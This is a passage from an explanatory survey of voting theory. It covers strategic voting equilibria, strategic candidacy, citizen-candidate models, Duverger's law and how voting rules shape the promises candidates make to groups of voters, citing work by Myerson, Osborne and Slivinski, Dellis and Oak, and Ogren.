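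Jean-François Laslier proved a general version in 2009. According to Durand, Macé and Núñez (2023), in *Voter coordination in elections*, he showed that when there is a Condorcet winner, approval voting has a single equilibrium, which elects that candidate. Like Myerson and Weber, he assumed that a trailing candidate is much less likely than a stronger one to be in a close race. This need not be true in models with random turnout, because the same voters may approve two candidates, so those candidates' totals rise and fall together. In 2010, Núñez found examples in which approval voting has an equilibrium that elects someone other than the Condorcet winner. Such equilibria seem to be rare. Durand and colleagues generated 10,000 random electorates with three candidates and looked for equilibria in which voters' choices depend only on how they rank the candidates. Of the electorates with a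 Condorcet winner, about 0.1 percent had an equilibrium of this kind that elected someone else.

The Borda count and approval voting have the same Cox threshold, but strategic voters behave differently under them. When everyone expects a close race between two of three candidates, a Borda voter puts one of them first and the other last, so the third candidate gets exactly one point from everybody. She therefore always finishes between the other two, unless all three tie. With candidates at 20, 50 and 90, if voters expect a race between L and R, L gets 110 points, M 100 and R 90. Voters should then expect a race between L and M, but if they vote on that expectation, M finishes first and R second. Under the Borda count with three candidates, an expected close race between only two of them never happens. Myerson and Weber's positioning results cover only plurality and approval voting.

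Cox argued in 1985 that in a three-candidate race under approval voting, at least one candidate will choose the median position and can expect to win. Myerson and Weber extend this to any number of candidates. They also make voters' beliefs part of the equilibrium, so voters may neglect one candidate and take another seriously even if both hold the same position.

The advantage of approval voting over plurality voting depends on a model's assumptions about voters and candidates. In *Multiple Votes, Multiple Candidacies and Polarization*, Dellis and Oak (2013) find that plurality voting has the advantage when voters are sincere and citizens decide whether to run.

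### Strategic decisions to run

Markus Brill and Vincent Conitzer's *Strategic Voting and Strategic Candidacy* studies candidates who have fixed positions and decide whether to run, unlike Myerson and Weber's candidates, who always run but can change their positions. Voters then rank the candidates who run. Voters and candidates have single-peaked preferences and the number of voters is odd, so there is always a Condorcet winner. Each candidate most prefers to win herself. Brill and Conitzer consider "majority-consistent" rules, which elect any candidate ranked first by more than half of the voters. These include plurality voting, runoffs, IRV and Condorcet methods, but not the Borda count.

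A candidate may help herself by not running. Suppose three voters favor the left candidate, two favor the middle one and four favor the right one. If all three candidates run and everyone votes sincerely, the right candidate wins under plurality voting. If the left candidate withdraws, her voters move to the middle candidate, who wins five to four. The left candidate prefers this to a win by the right candidate.

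Sometimes one withdrawal is not enough to elect the Condorcet winner. Suppose that five candidates, in order from left to right, have 11, 3, 3, 3 and 3 supporters. The first wins under plurality voting, although the second is the Condorcet winner. No other candidate can change this result by withdrawing alone, and neither can any single voter by switching votes. If the three candidates farthest to the right withdrew together, the second candidate would win by 12 to 11.

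The outcome therefore depends on whether people can act in groups. Brill and Conitzer combine three assumptions about voters with three about candidates. The table shows whether the Condorcet winner is certain to win under every majority-consistent rule.

| | Voters are sincere | No single voter can gain by changing her ballot | No group of voters can gain by changing their ballots |
|---|---|---|---|
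| All candidates run | No | No | Yes |
| No single candidate can gain by entering or leaving | No | No | Yes |
| No group of candidates can gain by entering or leaving | Yes | No | Yes |

If the Condorcet winner runs but another candidate wins, a majority of voters prefer the Condorcet winner to that candidate. They can all rank her first, and a majority-consistent rule must then elect her. So if no group of voters can gain by changing their votes, she wins whenever she runs, and she therefore runs.

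When voters are sincere, groups of candidates can have the same effect. Suppose the current winner is to the left of the Condorcet winner. All the candidates to the right of the Condorcet winner prefer her to the current winner. If they withdraw and she runs, every voter whose favorite is the Condorcet winner or someone to her right will rank her first, and these voters are a majority.

If candidates can coordinate, sincere voters and perfectly coordinated voters both elect the Condorcet winner, but voters who can only act alone (the middle column) may not. Suppose there are three candidates and three voters, each of whom favors a different candidate, and all three vote for the right candidate whenever she runs. No voter acting alone can change a three-to-nothing result, and the right candidate does not want to withdraw, so she wins even if she is not the Condorcet winner.

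The results don't extend to the Borda count. Suppose three voters rank the candidates A-B-C and two rank them B-C-A. A has a majority of first places, but B wins the Borda count by 7 points to 6. A would win if C withdrew, but C prefers B to A and so has no reason to withdraw. Under sincere Borda voting, A cannot win in any equilibrium in which groups of candidates can coordinate.

On a line, the outcome is easy to work out under some conditions, because one only has to find the Condorcet winner. Brill and Conitzer also study successive elimination without assuming single-peaked preferences. In this committee procedure, two candidates face each other, the winner faces the next, and so on. Voters reason backward from the last vote, and each candidate runs only if she can't do better by staying out. Brill and Conitzer ask whether a given candidate could win for some order of votes and some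 preferences among the candidates.

They prove that this problem is NP-complete. A proposed solution to such a problem is quick to check, but no known method for finding one stays fast in all cases as the problem grows. The difficulty comes from the number of possible sets of candidates, which doubles with each additional candidate. This matters little for most elections, since ten candidates can form only 1,024 sets and a computer can check them all.

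### Comparing rules that have several equilibria

A voting rule can have several equilibria, so a ranking of rules depends on which equilibria analysts compare. Durand and colleagues show that in three-candidate elections with a Condorcet winner, approval and plurality voting both have an equilibrium that elects that candidate. If voters always reached the best equilibrium, the two rules would therefore be equally good at electing the Condorcet winner in these elections.

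Approval and plurality voting differ in their worst equilibria. Durand and colleagues measure how well the winner suits voters on a scale where each voter values her first choice at 1 and her last choice at 0. They assume that voters' values for their second choices are spread symmetrically around 1/2. If there is a Condorcet winner, the candidate who wins under approval voting has an average value above 1/2, apart from exceptional kinds of equilibrium. Under plurality voting, the winner's average value can be close to 1/4.

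This matters less the better voters can coordinate. In the example with candidates at 20, 50 and 90, the 65 voters who prefer M to L could agree to vote for M. By Brill and Conitzer's theorem, perfectly coordinated voters would always elect the Condorcet winner under plurality voting, IRV or a Condorcet method, so on a line these rules would all elect the same candidate. The case for approval voting over plurality therefore depends on coordination being difficult.

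One way to choose among equilibria is to discard the fragile ones. In Weber's example, C wins under plurality voting only if A and B look almost equally strong. Once a close race between B and C seems more than 10/9 times as likely as one between A and C, A's supporters switch to B. A small lead in a poll could start this process. According to Durand and colleagues, Mark Fey showed in 1997 that such equilibria are unstable. Myerson makes a similar argument but admits that it lacks a rigorous general theory. Discarding this equilibrium leaves two others, and stability doesn't help to choose between A and B.

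Durand and colleagues use opinion polls to select an equilibrium. Their simulation starts with a random poll. After each new poll, some voters switch to the ballot that is best given recent polls, and this continues until the votes settle or 1,000 polls have passed. In elections with a Condorcet winner, that candidate won 99.96 percent of the time under approval voting, 66.1 percent under plurality voting, and 49.5 percent under antiplurality voting, where votes never settled. Approval voting still elected the Condorcet winner more often than the other two when half of the voters always supported just their favorite.

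The figure for plurality voting comes largely from the random first poll. Under plurality, voters concentrate on the two candidates who seem to be the main contenders at the start, and the third never recovers. Because the first poll is unrelated to preferences, the Condorcet winner is the third candidate one time in three. Polls that reflected sincere support would probably leave out a popular Condorcet winner less often, but a central candidate squeezed between two rivals might still start in third place. The simulation also keeps the three candidates fixed, so it shows only how voters might choose among equilibria for one slate. Predicting candidates' positions would require a theory of which equilibrium voters would choose after every move a candidate might make.

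Another approach is to change the assumption about what voters know. Everyone abandons the third candidate only if voters know the state of the race and know that others know it too. Myatt (2007) instead assumes that each voter has private information about how popular the candidates are. His model has only one equilibrium, in which only some supporters of the weaker candidate desert her. For approval voting, *One Person Many Votes* (2008) finds a single equilibrium when voters in the majority want the same thing but have different information about which candidate would provide it.

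According to Durand and colleagues, Robert Forsythe and others found in 1993 that polls help voters in laboratory elections coordinate. In a later experiment with a divided majority, they found that the candidate who would lose to each of the others head-to-head won less often under approval voting than under plurality voting.

When the winner depends on voters' beliefs about who can win, candidates also have reason to influence those beliefs. Myerson and Weber distinguish campaigning to change voters' preferences from campaigning only to change their view of who can win. In the example with candidates at 20, 50 and 90, most voters already prefer M's position to either rival's. Under plurality voting she gains nothing by changing her policies, but she would win by 65 to 35 if she could convince voters that the race was between her and L.

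## Who decides to run

In Myerson and Weber's model, candidates can take any position but always run. In most elections, people also decide whether to run, and the voting rule affects that decision. The rule can therefore change policy by bringing candidates into a race or keeping them out. Even the possibility of a new candidate can affect the positions the others take.

### Keeping a third candidate out

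Two candidates at the median are in equilibrium only if nobody else can run. Under plurality voting, a newcomer can beat them by taking a position right beside theirs. *Spatial Equilibrium with Entry* (Palfrey, 1984) models two established parties that foresee this. They choose positions simultaneously, and a third party then chooses its own. Each voter votes for the party they like best, and every party wants as many votes as possible.

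If 100 voters lie evenly between 0 and 100, the established parties stand at 25 and 75 and the newcomer at 50. The newcomer loses with 25 votes to 37.5 for each of the others. The established parties stay where they are because of how the newcomer would respond to a move:

- With the parties at 25 and 75, the newcomer gets 25 votes anywhere between them, and slightly fewer just outside them.
- If the party at 25 moves to 30, the newcomer would get only 22.5 votes in the gap, but 29.5 at 29. She goes to 29, and the party at 30 is left with 23 votes.
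- If it moves to 20 instead, the newcomer stays in the gap. If she stands in the middle of it, the party at 20 gets 33.75 votes.

Palfrey offers this to explain why two-party systems last, since the established parties' positions generally prevent a third party from winning. Osborne reports that the result is essentially the same if the established parties choose in turn. It depends much more on what the parties want. If each wants the largest possible margin over its strongest rival, the established parties stand at 30 and 70. But if candidates care only about winning and would rather stay out than lose, one of the first two stands at the median, the other stays out, and the last to choose also stands at the median. If all three can enter whenever they like, only one runs, because if a second ran, the third could enter and win.

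Uncertainty about voters can again lead candidates to take different positions. Osborne (2000), in *Entry-Deterring Policy Differentiation by Electoral Candidates*, considers three potential candidates who want only to win. He finds that with enough uncertainty, there is an equilibrium in which two enter at different positions and the third either stays out or enters between them.

### Running or withdrawing to change the winner

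A candidate who can't win may still be able to choose the winner. In the election with L at 30, M at 44 and R at 72, R wins under plurality voting. If M withdrew, L would beat R by 51 to 49. M would prefer L to win, because L is 14 points from her and R is 28. Economists use the term strategic candidacy for decisions to run or withdraw based on their effect on who wins.

Under IRV, L wins. R has a reason to withdraw because M, who is closer to R than L is, would then beat L by 63 to 37. Sarah Palin was in R's position in Alaska in August 2022. If she had withdrawn and voters' rankings had stayed the same, Begich would have won. Under a Condorcet method, M wins whether or not L or R withdraws.

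*Strategic Candidacy and Voting Procedures* (Dutta, Jackson and Le Breton, 2001) considers elections with at least three potential candidates and rules that pick one winner using only voters' rankings of the people who run. It proves that if such a rule always elects a candidate whom all voters rank first, and is not a dictatorship, then for some rankings a losing candidate would change the winner by withdrawing.

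A cycle shows why this holds for the standard rules. Suppose three voters rank the candidates A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, and the rule elects A. If B withdraws, C beats A by two votes to one. B loses either way, but she has a reason to withdraw if she prefers C to A. The same argument applies if the rule elects B or C, and it works for any rule that follows the majority when two candidates run. The theorem extends the conclusion to other rules.

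The 1998 draft of the paper also examines successive elimination. Depending on the order of the votes, more candidates can win if they decide strategically whether to run than if they all must run. *Strategic candidacy for multivalued voting procedures*, by Eraslan and McLennan, extends the framework to rules that can produce several winners and to voters who rank some candidates equally.

The theorem assumes that voters may hold any rankings. If voters and candidates lie on a line and the number of voters is odd, there is always a Condorcet winner, and she remains the Condorcet winner when someone else withdraws. Condorcet methods therefore avoid the problem on a line, as in the example with L, M and R, but plurality voting and IRV do not. Green-Armytage notes that the theorem also leaves out approval voting, which doesn't use rankings. If voters approve everyone within a fixed distance,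 a loser's withdrawal doesn't change anyone else's total, but it can if voters adjust their approvals to who is running.

Lang, Maudet and colleagues (2013), in *New Results on Equilibria in Strategic Candidacy*, asked which voting rules always have a stable slate, meaning one that nobody on it wants to leave and nobody else wants to join. They assume an odd number of sincere voters and candidates who each rank themselves first. In one of their examples, seven voters rank four candidates, and C wins the Borda count with 12 points to 10 for each of the others. If D withdraws, A wins with 8 points to C's 7 and B's 6. D prefers A to C, so she withdraws, and the remaining slate is stable.

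With three potential candidates, every rule has a stable slate. With four, Condorcet methods always have one, but plurality voting, antiplurality voting, IRV and two-round runoffs sometimes have none, so candidates could keep entering and leaving. With five, even the Borda count and minimax can lack one. Lang and colleagues found that one prominent rule, the Copeland rule, always has a stable slate, however many potential candidates there are. It elects the candidate who wins the most one-to-one contests. When there is a Condorcet winner, a slate is stable under a Condorcet method exactly when she is on it.

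These results show what can happen, but not how often. In Green-Armytage's simulations of eight rules, plurality voting most often gave losing candidates a reason to leave, and the Borda count most often gave them a reason to enter. Suppose A stands at 40 and B at 70, so A wins by 55 to 45. A third candidate then enters at 75. Under plurality voting, she takes votes only from B, and A still wins. Under the Borda count, A's 55 supporters still rank B second, while most of B's original supporters rank A last. B wins with 117.5 points to A's 112.5 and the newcomer's 70. The newcomer finishes last, but by entering she moves the winning position from 40 to 70, much closer to her own.

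The incentive to leave the race under plurality voting also helps explain why parties hold primaries. Green-Armytage describes a party as an association of like-minded people who nominate one candidate and ask the others not to run.

### Citizens as candidates

In citizen-candidate models, citizens decide whether to run and, if they win, carry out the policy they prefer. Voters know what each candidate would do in office, so candidates cannot credibly promise anything else. A voting rule can therefore change policy by changing who runs or who wins among the same candidates, but it cannot change a candidate's position. Osborne and Slivinski published one such model in *A Model of Political Competition with Citizen-Candidates* (1996), and Timothy Besley and Stephen Coate independently published another in 1997.

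In Osborne and Slivinski's model, citizens on a line decide simultaneously whether to run, and everyone then votes sincerely. Running has a cost c, and winning brings a benefit b in addition to the policy. Each citizen also loses as many points as the distance between her favorite policy and the winner's. Suppose b and c are both 10, and the candidates stand at 40 and 60, so they tie. For the candidate at 40, running is worth:

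½ × 10 − ½ × 20 − 10 = −15

Staying out is worth −20, because the winner would certainly be 20 points away. She therefore runs, although office alone wouldn't repay the cost.

Let b be the benefit of winning office and c the cost of running. If b is at most 2c, one citizen can run unopposed in equilibrium. If b is a little more than 2c, every equilibrium under plurality voting has exactly two candidates. An equilibrium with three or more candidates requires b to be at least 3c.

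Under plurality voting, two candidates never share a position, because a third citizen with a position close to theirs would enter and win. They also can't be too far apart, or a citizen between them would enter and win. If voters are spread evenly from 0 to 100, a newcomer at 50 wins when the two candidates are each more than 33.3 points from the median.

Two-round runoffs change both limits. Two candidates can both stay at the median, because a newcomer next to them reaches the second round but loses there. Candidates on opposite sides of the median have to be closer together than in a one-round election, because a newcomer just inside one of them needs to beat only that one to reach the second round, which she then wins. With evenly spread voters, she can do this if the candidates are more than 25 points from the median.

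Osborne and Slivinski's argument extends to Condorcet methods, which they did not study. Let c be the cost of running and b the benefit of holding office. A citizen at the median can beat two candidates who stand on opposite sides of it, so she would stay out only if each candidate's distance from her were at most c − b. But the two would run against each other only if that distance were at least c − b/2. These conditions can't both hold if b is greater than zero, so the two candidates can't take different positions.

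The following table compares the rules when voters are evenly spread and b is between 2c and 3c. With two candidates and one possible newcomer, IRV works like a runoff.

| Rule | Where two candidates can stand in equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Plurality | On opposite sides of 50, each less than 33.3 points from it |
| Two-round runoff or IRV | Both at 50, or on opposite sides of it, each less than 25 points away |
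| Condorcet method | Both at 50 |

When b is larger, runoffs can have many candidates at the median. An equilibrium with k candidates there exists whenever b is between kc and (k + 1)c. Under plurality voting, at most two candidates ever share a position.

Some candidates run even though they are certain to lose. Suppose L is at 20 and R is at 80, and R would beat L by 56 to 44. M, at 45, is closer to L than to R. If she runs, she takes 18 votes from R and 6 from L, so L and R tie with 38 each and M gets 24. This reduces the expected distance between her and the winner from 35 points to 30, so she gains by running if the cost to her is equivalent to less than five points. Osborne and Slivinski compare this with Ross Perot's 1992 presidential campaign, which seemed to intensify when George Bush's chances improved. With three candidates, this kind of equilibrium is possible only if voters are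 unevenly distributed. It can't occur in a runoff system, because a third candidate who is sure to miss the second round doesn't affect who reaches it.

Runoffs also have more three-candidate equilibria than the 1996 paper identified. Osborne and Slivinski (2023), in *Correction to "A model of political competition with citizen-candidates"*, give an example by Benjamin Solow with evenly spread voters and candidates at 20, 40 and 80. The candidate at 80 leads the first round with 40 percent, and the other two tie at 30 percent, so each has an even chance of advancing. In the second round, the candidate at 40 would beat the candidate at 80, while the candidate at 20 would tie. The candidate at 40 therefore wins the election half the time, and the other two each win a quarter of the time.

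Besley and Coate assume strategic voters, which removes the limit on how far apart two candidates can be under plurality voting. With candidates at 5 and 95, a newcomer at 50 would win if everyone voted sincerely. But if voters expect her to lose, they won't vote for her, so she stays out. According to the lecture slides *Models of the Policy Process I*, citizen-candidate models can handle several policy dimensions, where the Hotelling–Downs game usually has no equilibrium, but they often have many equilibria.

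### Clusters of similar candidates

A voting rule can also affect how many candidates run on the same side. Dellis and Oak show why this matters with an example in which a community elects someone to set a tax rate between 0 and 100 percent. Two potential candidates favor a low rate, two favor 50 percent, and two favor a high rate, with the low and high rates equally far from 50. Voters vote sincerely, and their preferred rates are twice as dense between 40 and 60 as elsewhere. Candidates care only about policy and the cost of running.

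Suppose one candidate is at 25 and another is at 75. Under plurality voting, a newcomer at 50 wins with 37.5 percent of the vote to 31.25 percent for each of the others. Requiring everyone to vote for two candidates seems to help her even more, because everyone would vote for her and for the nearer of her rivals. If the slate of candidates were fixed, the extra vote would therefore favor the center.

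But a second candidate at 25 now has a reason to run. If she stays out, the low-tax voters must give their second votes to the candidate at 75. If she runs, they can vote for both candidates on their own side without splitting their support. The same is true at 75, so two candidates run at each position. A newcomer at 50 still gets 37.5 percent, because only voters near the middle vote for her. Each of those voters gives a second vote to one of the other four candidates, who now get about 40.6 percent each, so the newcomer would lose and stays out.

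In this example, candidates can be as far apart as 30 and 70 in equilibrium under plurality voting, and as far apart as 22 and 78 under the two-vote rule. The wider gap under the two-vote rule depends on having enough potential candidates. If there are fewer like-minded candidates at each position than votes each voter must cast, voters have to give some votes to the center, and the rule leads to less polarization than plurality voting.

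Approval voting can allow the clusters to be even farther apart. Suppose all voters approve the cluster on their side, and those near the middle also approve the newcomer. Each candidate in a cluster then has 50 percent approval, so the newcomer needs approval from more than half the electorate to beat them. In the tax example, clusters at 11 and 89 would keep her out.

This depends on how sincere voters fill in their approval ballots. If they instead approve everyone they like better than the average candidate, they all approve the newcomer, and approval voting leads to less polarization than plurality voting. Dellis and Oak say that only evidence can settle which assumption is right.

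Strategic voters also reverse the comparison, so that approval voting leads to less polarization than plurality voting when candidates cannot commit to a policy other than their own. Under approval voting, strategic voters can support a newcomer at 50 without giving up their influence on the race between the clusters. The newcomer gets at least the votes of those who like her best, while each cluster gets at most half, so the clusters can't be too far apart without her winning. Plurality voting doesn't limit the distance between the clusters in this way.

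Dellis and Oak showed in 2007 that the ranking reverses again if candidates can commit to any policy. Under plurality voting, candidates then settle close to the median, while approval voting still allows clusters farther out. Myerson and Weber found that approval voting leads to the median, but they took the number of candidates as given, so in their model no one can form a cluster by persuading like-minded people to run.

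IRV does not encourage several candidates to run at the same position. Dellis and Oak show that a second candidate there only adds a round to the count, because when one of the two is eliminated, her votes pass to the other. Running costs money, so the second candidate stays out, and each position has at most one candidate. They conclude that IRV leads to no more polarization than plurality voting.

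Plurality voting and IRV differ when voters are unevenly distributed. Suppose a candidate on the left and one on the right would tie in a two-way race. If a newcomer enters at the median, she gets 34 percent of first-choice votes, the left candidate gets 36, and the right candidate gets 30. She loses under plurality voting. Under IRV, the candidate on the right is eliminated and the newcomer wins by 64 to 36. If voters are distributed symmetrically, the two rules usually give the same result in this model. In Osborne and Slivinski's model, newcomers can also enter just inside one of the candidates, so IRV is stricter than plurality voting there even when voters are evenly spread.

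This looks more favorable to IRV than the simulations in which strategic candidates avoided the center. The results differ because Dellis and Oak's candidates can only run at their own position or stay out, so they can't move toward the center to squeeze out a moderate.

### Duverger's law

The French political scientist Maurice Duverger argued in the 1950s that plurality voting favors a two-party system, while proportional representation and runoffs favor many parties. This is now called Duverger's law. One explanation is that voters abandon candidates with no chance of winning, as in Myerson and Weber's voting equilibria. Osborne reports that Cox and Palfrey formalized this explanation for large electorates whose members don't know each other's preferences. Their result has the same exception, which arises when the second and third candidates seem equally strong.

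Timothy Feddersen's explanation assumes that voting takes effort. If voters know each other's preferences, nobody bothers to vote for a sure loser, so all candidates who get votes must tie, and each vote is decisive. If three positions had votes, someone voting for one of the outer ones could switch to another and make it the outright winner, which she would prefer to a random choice among all three. At most two positions can therefore get votes. Osborne doubts that the argument would hold if voters were unsure about each other's preferences.

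Even if everyone votes sincerely, candidates' decisions about whether to run can make two-candidate elections more likely under plurality voting than under runoffs. In Osborne and Slivinski's model, this holds in a strong sense, because whenever the costs of running and the benefits of winning allow a two-candidate equilibrium under a runoff, they also allow one under plurality voting. The claim that runoffs make larger fields more likely holds only in a weaker sense. For suitable costs and benefits, runoffs have equilibria with three or four candidates whatever the distribution of voters, while plurality voting has none for some distributions. But some three-candidate equilibria exist only under plurality voting.

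The number of serious candidates affects the positions they take. Under plurality voting, two candidates can both settle at the median voter's position, but three can't. Keeping third candidates out therefore removes a reason for the other two to move apart. The two may still stay apart because a third might run, as the parties do in Palfrey's model.

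## Whom candidates court under each rule

A candidate at 40 on the line offers everyone the same policy, and voters differ only in how much they like it. But candidates also make promises to particular groups, such as a bypass for one town or subsidies for one crop. They can offer something to everyone or concentrate on a group that will vote for them in return, and which works better depends on the voting rule.

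### Dividing a budget among voters

Myerson (1993) modeled this choice in *Incentives to Cultivate Favored Minorities Under Alternative Electoral Systems*. Each candidate may promise any voter any amount from zero up, as long as her promises average 1 per voter. Voters care only about what they are offered, so they rank the candidates by the size of their offers and vote sincerely. A candidate chooses how many voters get each amount, but which voters get it is random, so her rivals can't tell whom she favors.

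In equilibrium under plurality voting, each candidate offers different amounts to different voters. If every candidate offered 1 to everybody, one of them could offer nothing to a tenth of the voters and 1.11 to the rest, and win 90 percent of the vote. The equilibrium for K candidates follows from the condition that money must buy votes at the same rate whether a candidate spends it on large offers or small ones.

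1. Let F(x) be the share of voters to whom a candidate offers x or less. A voter with an offer of x from one candidate votes for her if the other K − 1 offers are all lower, and the chance of that is F(x)^(K−1).
2. If some offers won more votes per unit of money than others, candidates would shift their budgets toward them. So among the offers that candidates actually make, the chance of winning the vote must be proportional to x.
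3. Each candidate spends 1 per voter and wins 1/K of the votes on average. The chance of winning a vote with an offer of x is therefore x/K.
4. Setting F(x)^(K−1) equal to x/K gives the distribution of offers:

F(x) = (x/K)^(1/(K−1)), for x from 0 to K

No candidate offers more than K, because an offer of K is already certain to win the vote. The average offer is 1, as the budget requires.

With two candidates, F(x) is x/2, so offers are spread evenly from 0 to 2. With five, they run from 0 to 5, but most are small. Two-thirds of voters are offered less than the average, and more than a third are offered less than a tenth of it. The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, if everybody gets the same, to nearly 1, if one person gets everything. For these promises it is (K − 1)/(K + 1), which is 1/3 with two candidates and 2/3 with five.

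When more candidates run, their promises to voters become less equal, because a moderate offer is less likely to be the best one a voter receives. An offer of 1 wins a voter's support half the time against one rival but only a fifth of the time against four.

The same condition gives the equilibrium for other scoring rules, with expected points in place of the chance of a vote. Under the Borda count, a candidate gets a point for each rival who offers the voter less, so her expected points are proportional to F(x). In equilibrium, F(x) = x/2 for any number of candidates. Under antiplurality voting, she only needs to avoid making the lowest offer, so she spreads her budget over many voters.

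| Rule | Largest offer | Median offer | Share of the budget going to the best-treated tenth of voters | Share going to the worst-treated half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality, 2 candidates | 2 | 1 | 19% | 25% |
| Plurality, 5 candidates | 5 | 0.31 | 41% | 3% |
| Borda count, any number | 2 | 1 | 19% | 25% |
| Antiplurality, 5 candidates | 1.25 | 1.17 | 12.5% | 38% |

The largest offer is 1/(1 − c), where c is the Cox threshold. The threshold therefore determines both whether candidates can share a position on the line and the most they will promise a favored voter.

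The value of c also affects whether candidates promise public goods. In his 1999 lecture, Myerson supposed that the budget could either give each voter 1 euro on average or pay for a public good worth B euros to each voter. All the candidates promise the public good in equilibrium only if B is greater than 1/(1 − c), which is 5 under plurality voting with five candidates. If B is 4 and four candidates promise the public good, the fifth can offer 4.50 euros to each of 22 percent of the voters and nothing to anyone else. She wins with 22 percent of the vote to about 19.5 percent for each of the others, even though the public good is worth four times its cost.

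Under approval voting and the Borda count, c is 1/2 for any number of candidates, so the public good only has to be worth more than 2. A candidate would have to win over more than half the electorate to beat it, and her budget is too small for that.

Myerson also compared rules that fill several seats and found that candidates make the most unequal promises under rules that can guarantee minorities representation. One of these is the single transferable vote (STV), the version of IRV for several seats, in which voters rank the candidates and anyone who reaches a quota of votes is elected. Votes beyond the quota pass to the next candidates on the ballots, as do the votes of eliminated candidates. As with party lists, a little over a sixth of the votes is sure to win one of five seats, so a candidate can concentrate on 17 percent of the voters and promise each of them nearly six times the average.

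What voters receive after an election may not be as unequal as what parties promised them. Giertz's *Distributive consequences of plurality voting versus proportional representation* compares what voters receive under the two systems, using the same model, in which parties make identical promises under both. With the same number of parties, plurality voting leads to more inequality. This makes sense if a legislature combines several parties' promises, because one party may favor voters whom another neglects, whereas under plurality voting only the winner's promises count. But plurality voting usually has fewer parties. If it has two, as Duverger's law predicts, proportional representation leads to slightly more inequality once it has more than five.

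Duverger's law also weakens the table's case against plurality voting. If voters abandon all but two candidates, promises under plurality are exactly as unequal as under the Borda count. The large difference appears only when voters take several candidates seriously.

### Nudging simulated voters

The voters in Myerson's model have no loyalties, so a candidate can win over any of them equally easily. In most elections, some voters already like her and others would hardly consider her. *Candidate Incentive Distributions* (Ogren, 2023) measures how much a candidate gains from appealing to each kind of voter.

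One example has two voters and three candidates. Voter 1 ranks the candidates A-B-C and might come to prefer B to A. Voter 2 ranks them C-A-B and might also come to prefer B to A, but C will remain her favorite. B has time to talk to only one of the voters.

- Under plurality voting, B gains nothing from Voter 2, who will vote for C anyway.
- Under IRV, winning over Voter 2 helps if C drops out first, because B then has an extra vote in the last round against A. Winning over Voter 1 helps in the last round too, and it also gives B an extra first place.
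- Under a Condorcet method, the two are worth exactly the same. Either one adds a vote for B in the contest between A and B and changes no other contest.

Ogren's simulation applies this comparison to whole electorates of 72 voters, who belong to clusters of like-minded people and may care about several issues.

1. Five candidates run, and the program finds the winner under each rule.
2. For each candidate, it lines up the voters from those who like her least, compared with the other candidates, to those who like her most. It then divides them into 24 groups of three.
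3. It raises one group's opinion of her slightly and counts the votes again. On a ranked ballot, the nudge moves her up by 0.17 places on average. If she was losing and now wins, that group mattered to her.
4. It also lowers the group's opinion by the same amount. If she was winning and now loses, the group mattered too. The program subtracts the rare cases in which a candidate loses because voters like her more, or wins because they like her less.
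5. After up to 250,000 elections, it scales the results so that the average voter counts as 1. A group with a score of 2 is worth twice as much attention as the average.

The scores for all the groups make up the rule's Candidate Incentive Distribution. When voters are sincere, the group that most dislikes a candidate has a score of almost 0 under plurality voting, 0.31 under IRV and 0.64 under minimax, the Condorcet method in the test. Two-round runoffs resemble IRV. Under STAR voting, which adds a runoff between the two candidates with the highest scores, the distribution is slightly more even than under minimax.

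IRV gives candidates only a weak reason not to offend their opponents' supporters, because voters who like a candidate more than the median voter does are worth nearly three times as much to her as other voters. Under approval voting, voters with a middling opinion of a candidate are the most valuable to her, because they are the ones deciding whether to approve her.

Even a Condorcet method does not make all voters equally valuable to candidates. The result depends on how voters choose between the two strongest candidates, and voters who are torn between those two tend to like both slightly more than the median voter does.

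Ogren summarizes each distribution with a number that measures how much of the incentive would have to move, and how far, to make all voters equally valuable to a candidate. The number is 0 if they already are, and 0.25 if a candidate cares equally about everyone in the half of the electorate that likes her more and not at all about the rest.

| Rule | 3 candidates | 10 candidates |
|---|---|---|
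| Plurality | 0.178 | 0.287 |
| IRV | 0.114 | 0.172 |
| STAR | 0.080 | 0.028 |

With three candidates, IRV's incentives resemble STAR's more than plurality voting's, but the reverse is true with ten, because a candidate needs first-place rankings to survive the many early rounds. Under STAR and Condorcet methods, adding candidates spreads the incentives more evenly across voters. In a field of ten, two leading candidates can both be near the top, middle or bottom of a voter's ranking, so a wider variety of voters are torn between them.

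STV gives candidates an incentive to court a much narrower group of voters than IRV does. With 20 candidates for four seats, the voters who most dislike a candidate score 0.03, and one of her strongest supporters is worth about 23 times as much to her as the median voter. This agrees with Myerson's result for rules that guarantee seats to minorities. But the narrowness comes partly from how STV eliminates candidates. When Ogren eliminated the candidate with the weakest record in one-to-one contests, rather than the one with the fewest votes, the score of the voters who most dislike a candidate rose to 0.38.

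### What strategic voters change

Ogren then let the voters respond to polls with random errors. Under plurality voting, for instance, a voter considered both how much she preferred a candidate to the result she expected and how likely that candidate was to win. Under minimax, voters voted sincerely because strategic voting had not helped them in an earlier test.

The differences between the rules shrink a great deal as more voters become strategic. Hostile voters become much more valuable to candidates under plurality voting, runoffs and IRV, although these rules still give less balanced incentives than the others. A strategic voter whose favorite has no chance chooses between the leaders, so a leader can gain her vote without becoming her favorite. Under runoffs and IRV, almost all of the change has happened by the time 60 percent of voters are strategic.

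The result probably makes plurality voting look better than it is. The nudges change votes but not polls, and a plurality candidate needs good polls to persuade voters that she has a chance. Those polls record sincere first choices, so she has another reason to please her base.

Some voters name only their favorite, whatever they think of the others. When Ogren had a random 29 percent of voters do this, the most valuable voters under minimax and STAR were more often a candidate's firm supporters. Incentives under these rules were still more balanced than under IRV, and they would have been even if nearly half the voters had named only one candidate under minimax and STAR and none had done so under IRV. Ogren did not test voters who leave out only the candidates far from their own views. In McCune and colleagues' simulations, that pattern nearly closed the gap between IRV and Condorcet methods.

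The scores also depend on how Ogren measures support and positions the voters. When he measured support for a candidate by giving more weight to voters with strong feelings, the rules looked much more alike, although the scores of the most hostile voters hardly changed. When he placed voters and candidates on a single line, the rules differed more. The quarter of the electorate that liked a candidate least scored well under 0.1 under IRV, compared with about 0.3 in the main simulation. On a line, the last round usually has one candidate on each side of the center, and voters to the right of the right-hand candidate will hardly ever prefer the one on the left.

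Ogren's candidates keep fixed positions, unlike those in the simulation in which candidates avoided the center under IRV, so a high score for hostile voters doesn't mean that winners will be moderate. The scores measure which voters a candidate has the most incentive to court, and the effect of that incentive depends on the society. Where many small groups compete, as in Papua New Guinea, a voter with a middling opinion of a candidate probably belongs to another group, but where two large blocs face each other, as in Fiji or Northern Ireland, that voter may well belong to the candidate's own bloc.

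### When ranked ballots narrow a campaign

Advocates of IRV often argue that candidates will campaign more broadly because they need second preferences. Buisseret and Prato (2024) modeled this claim in *Politics Transformed?* and found that it holds for some electorates but not others.

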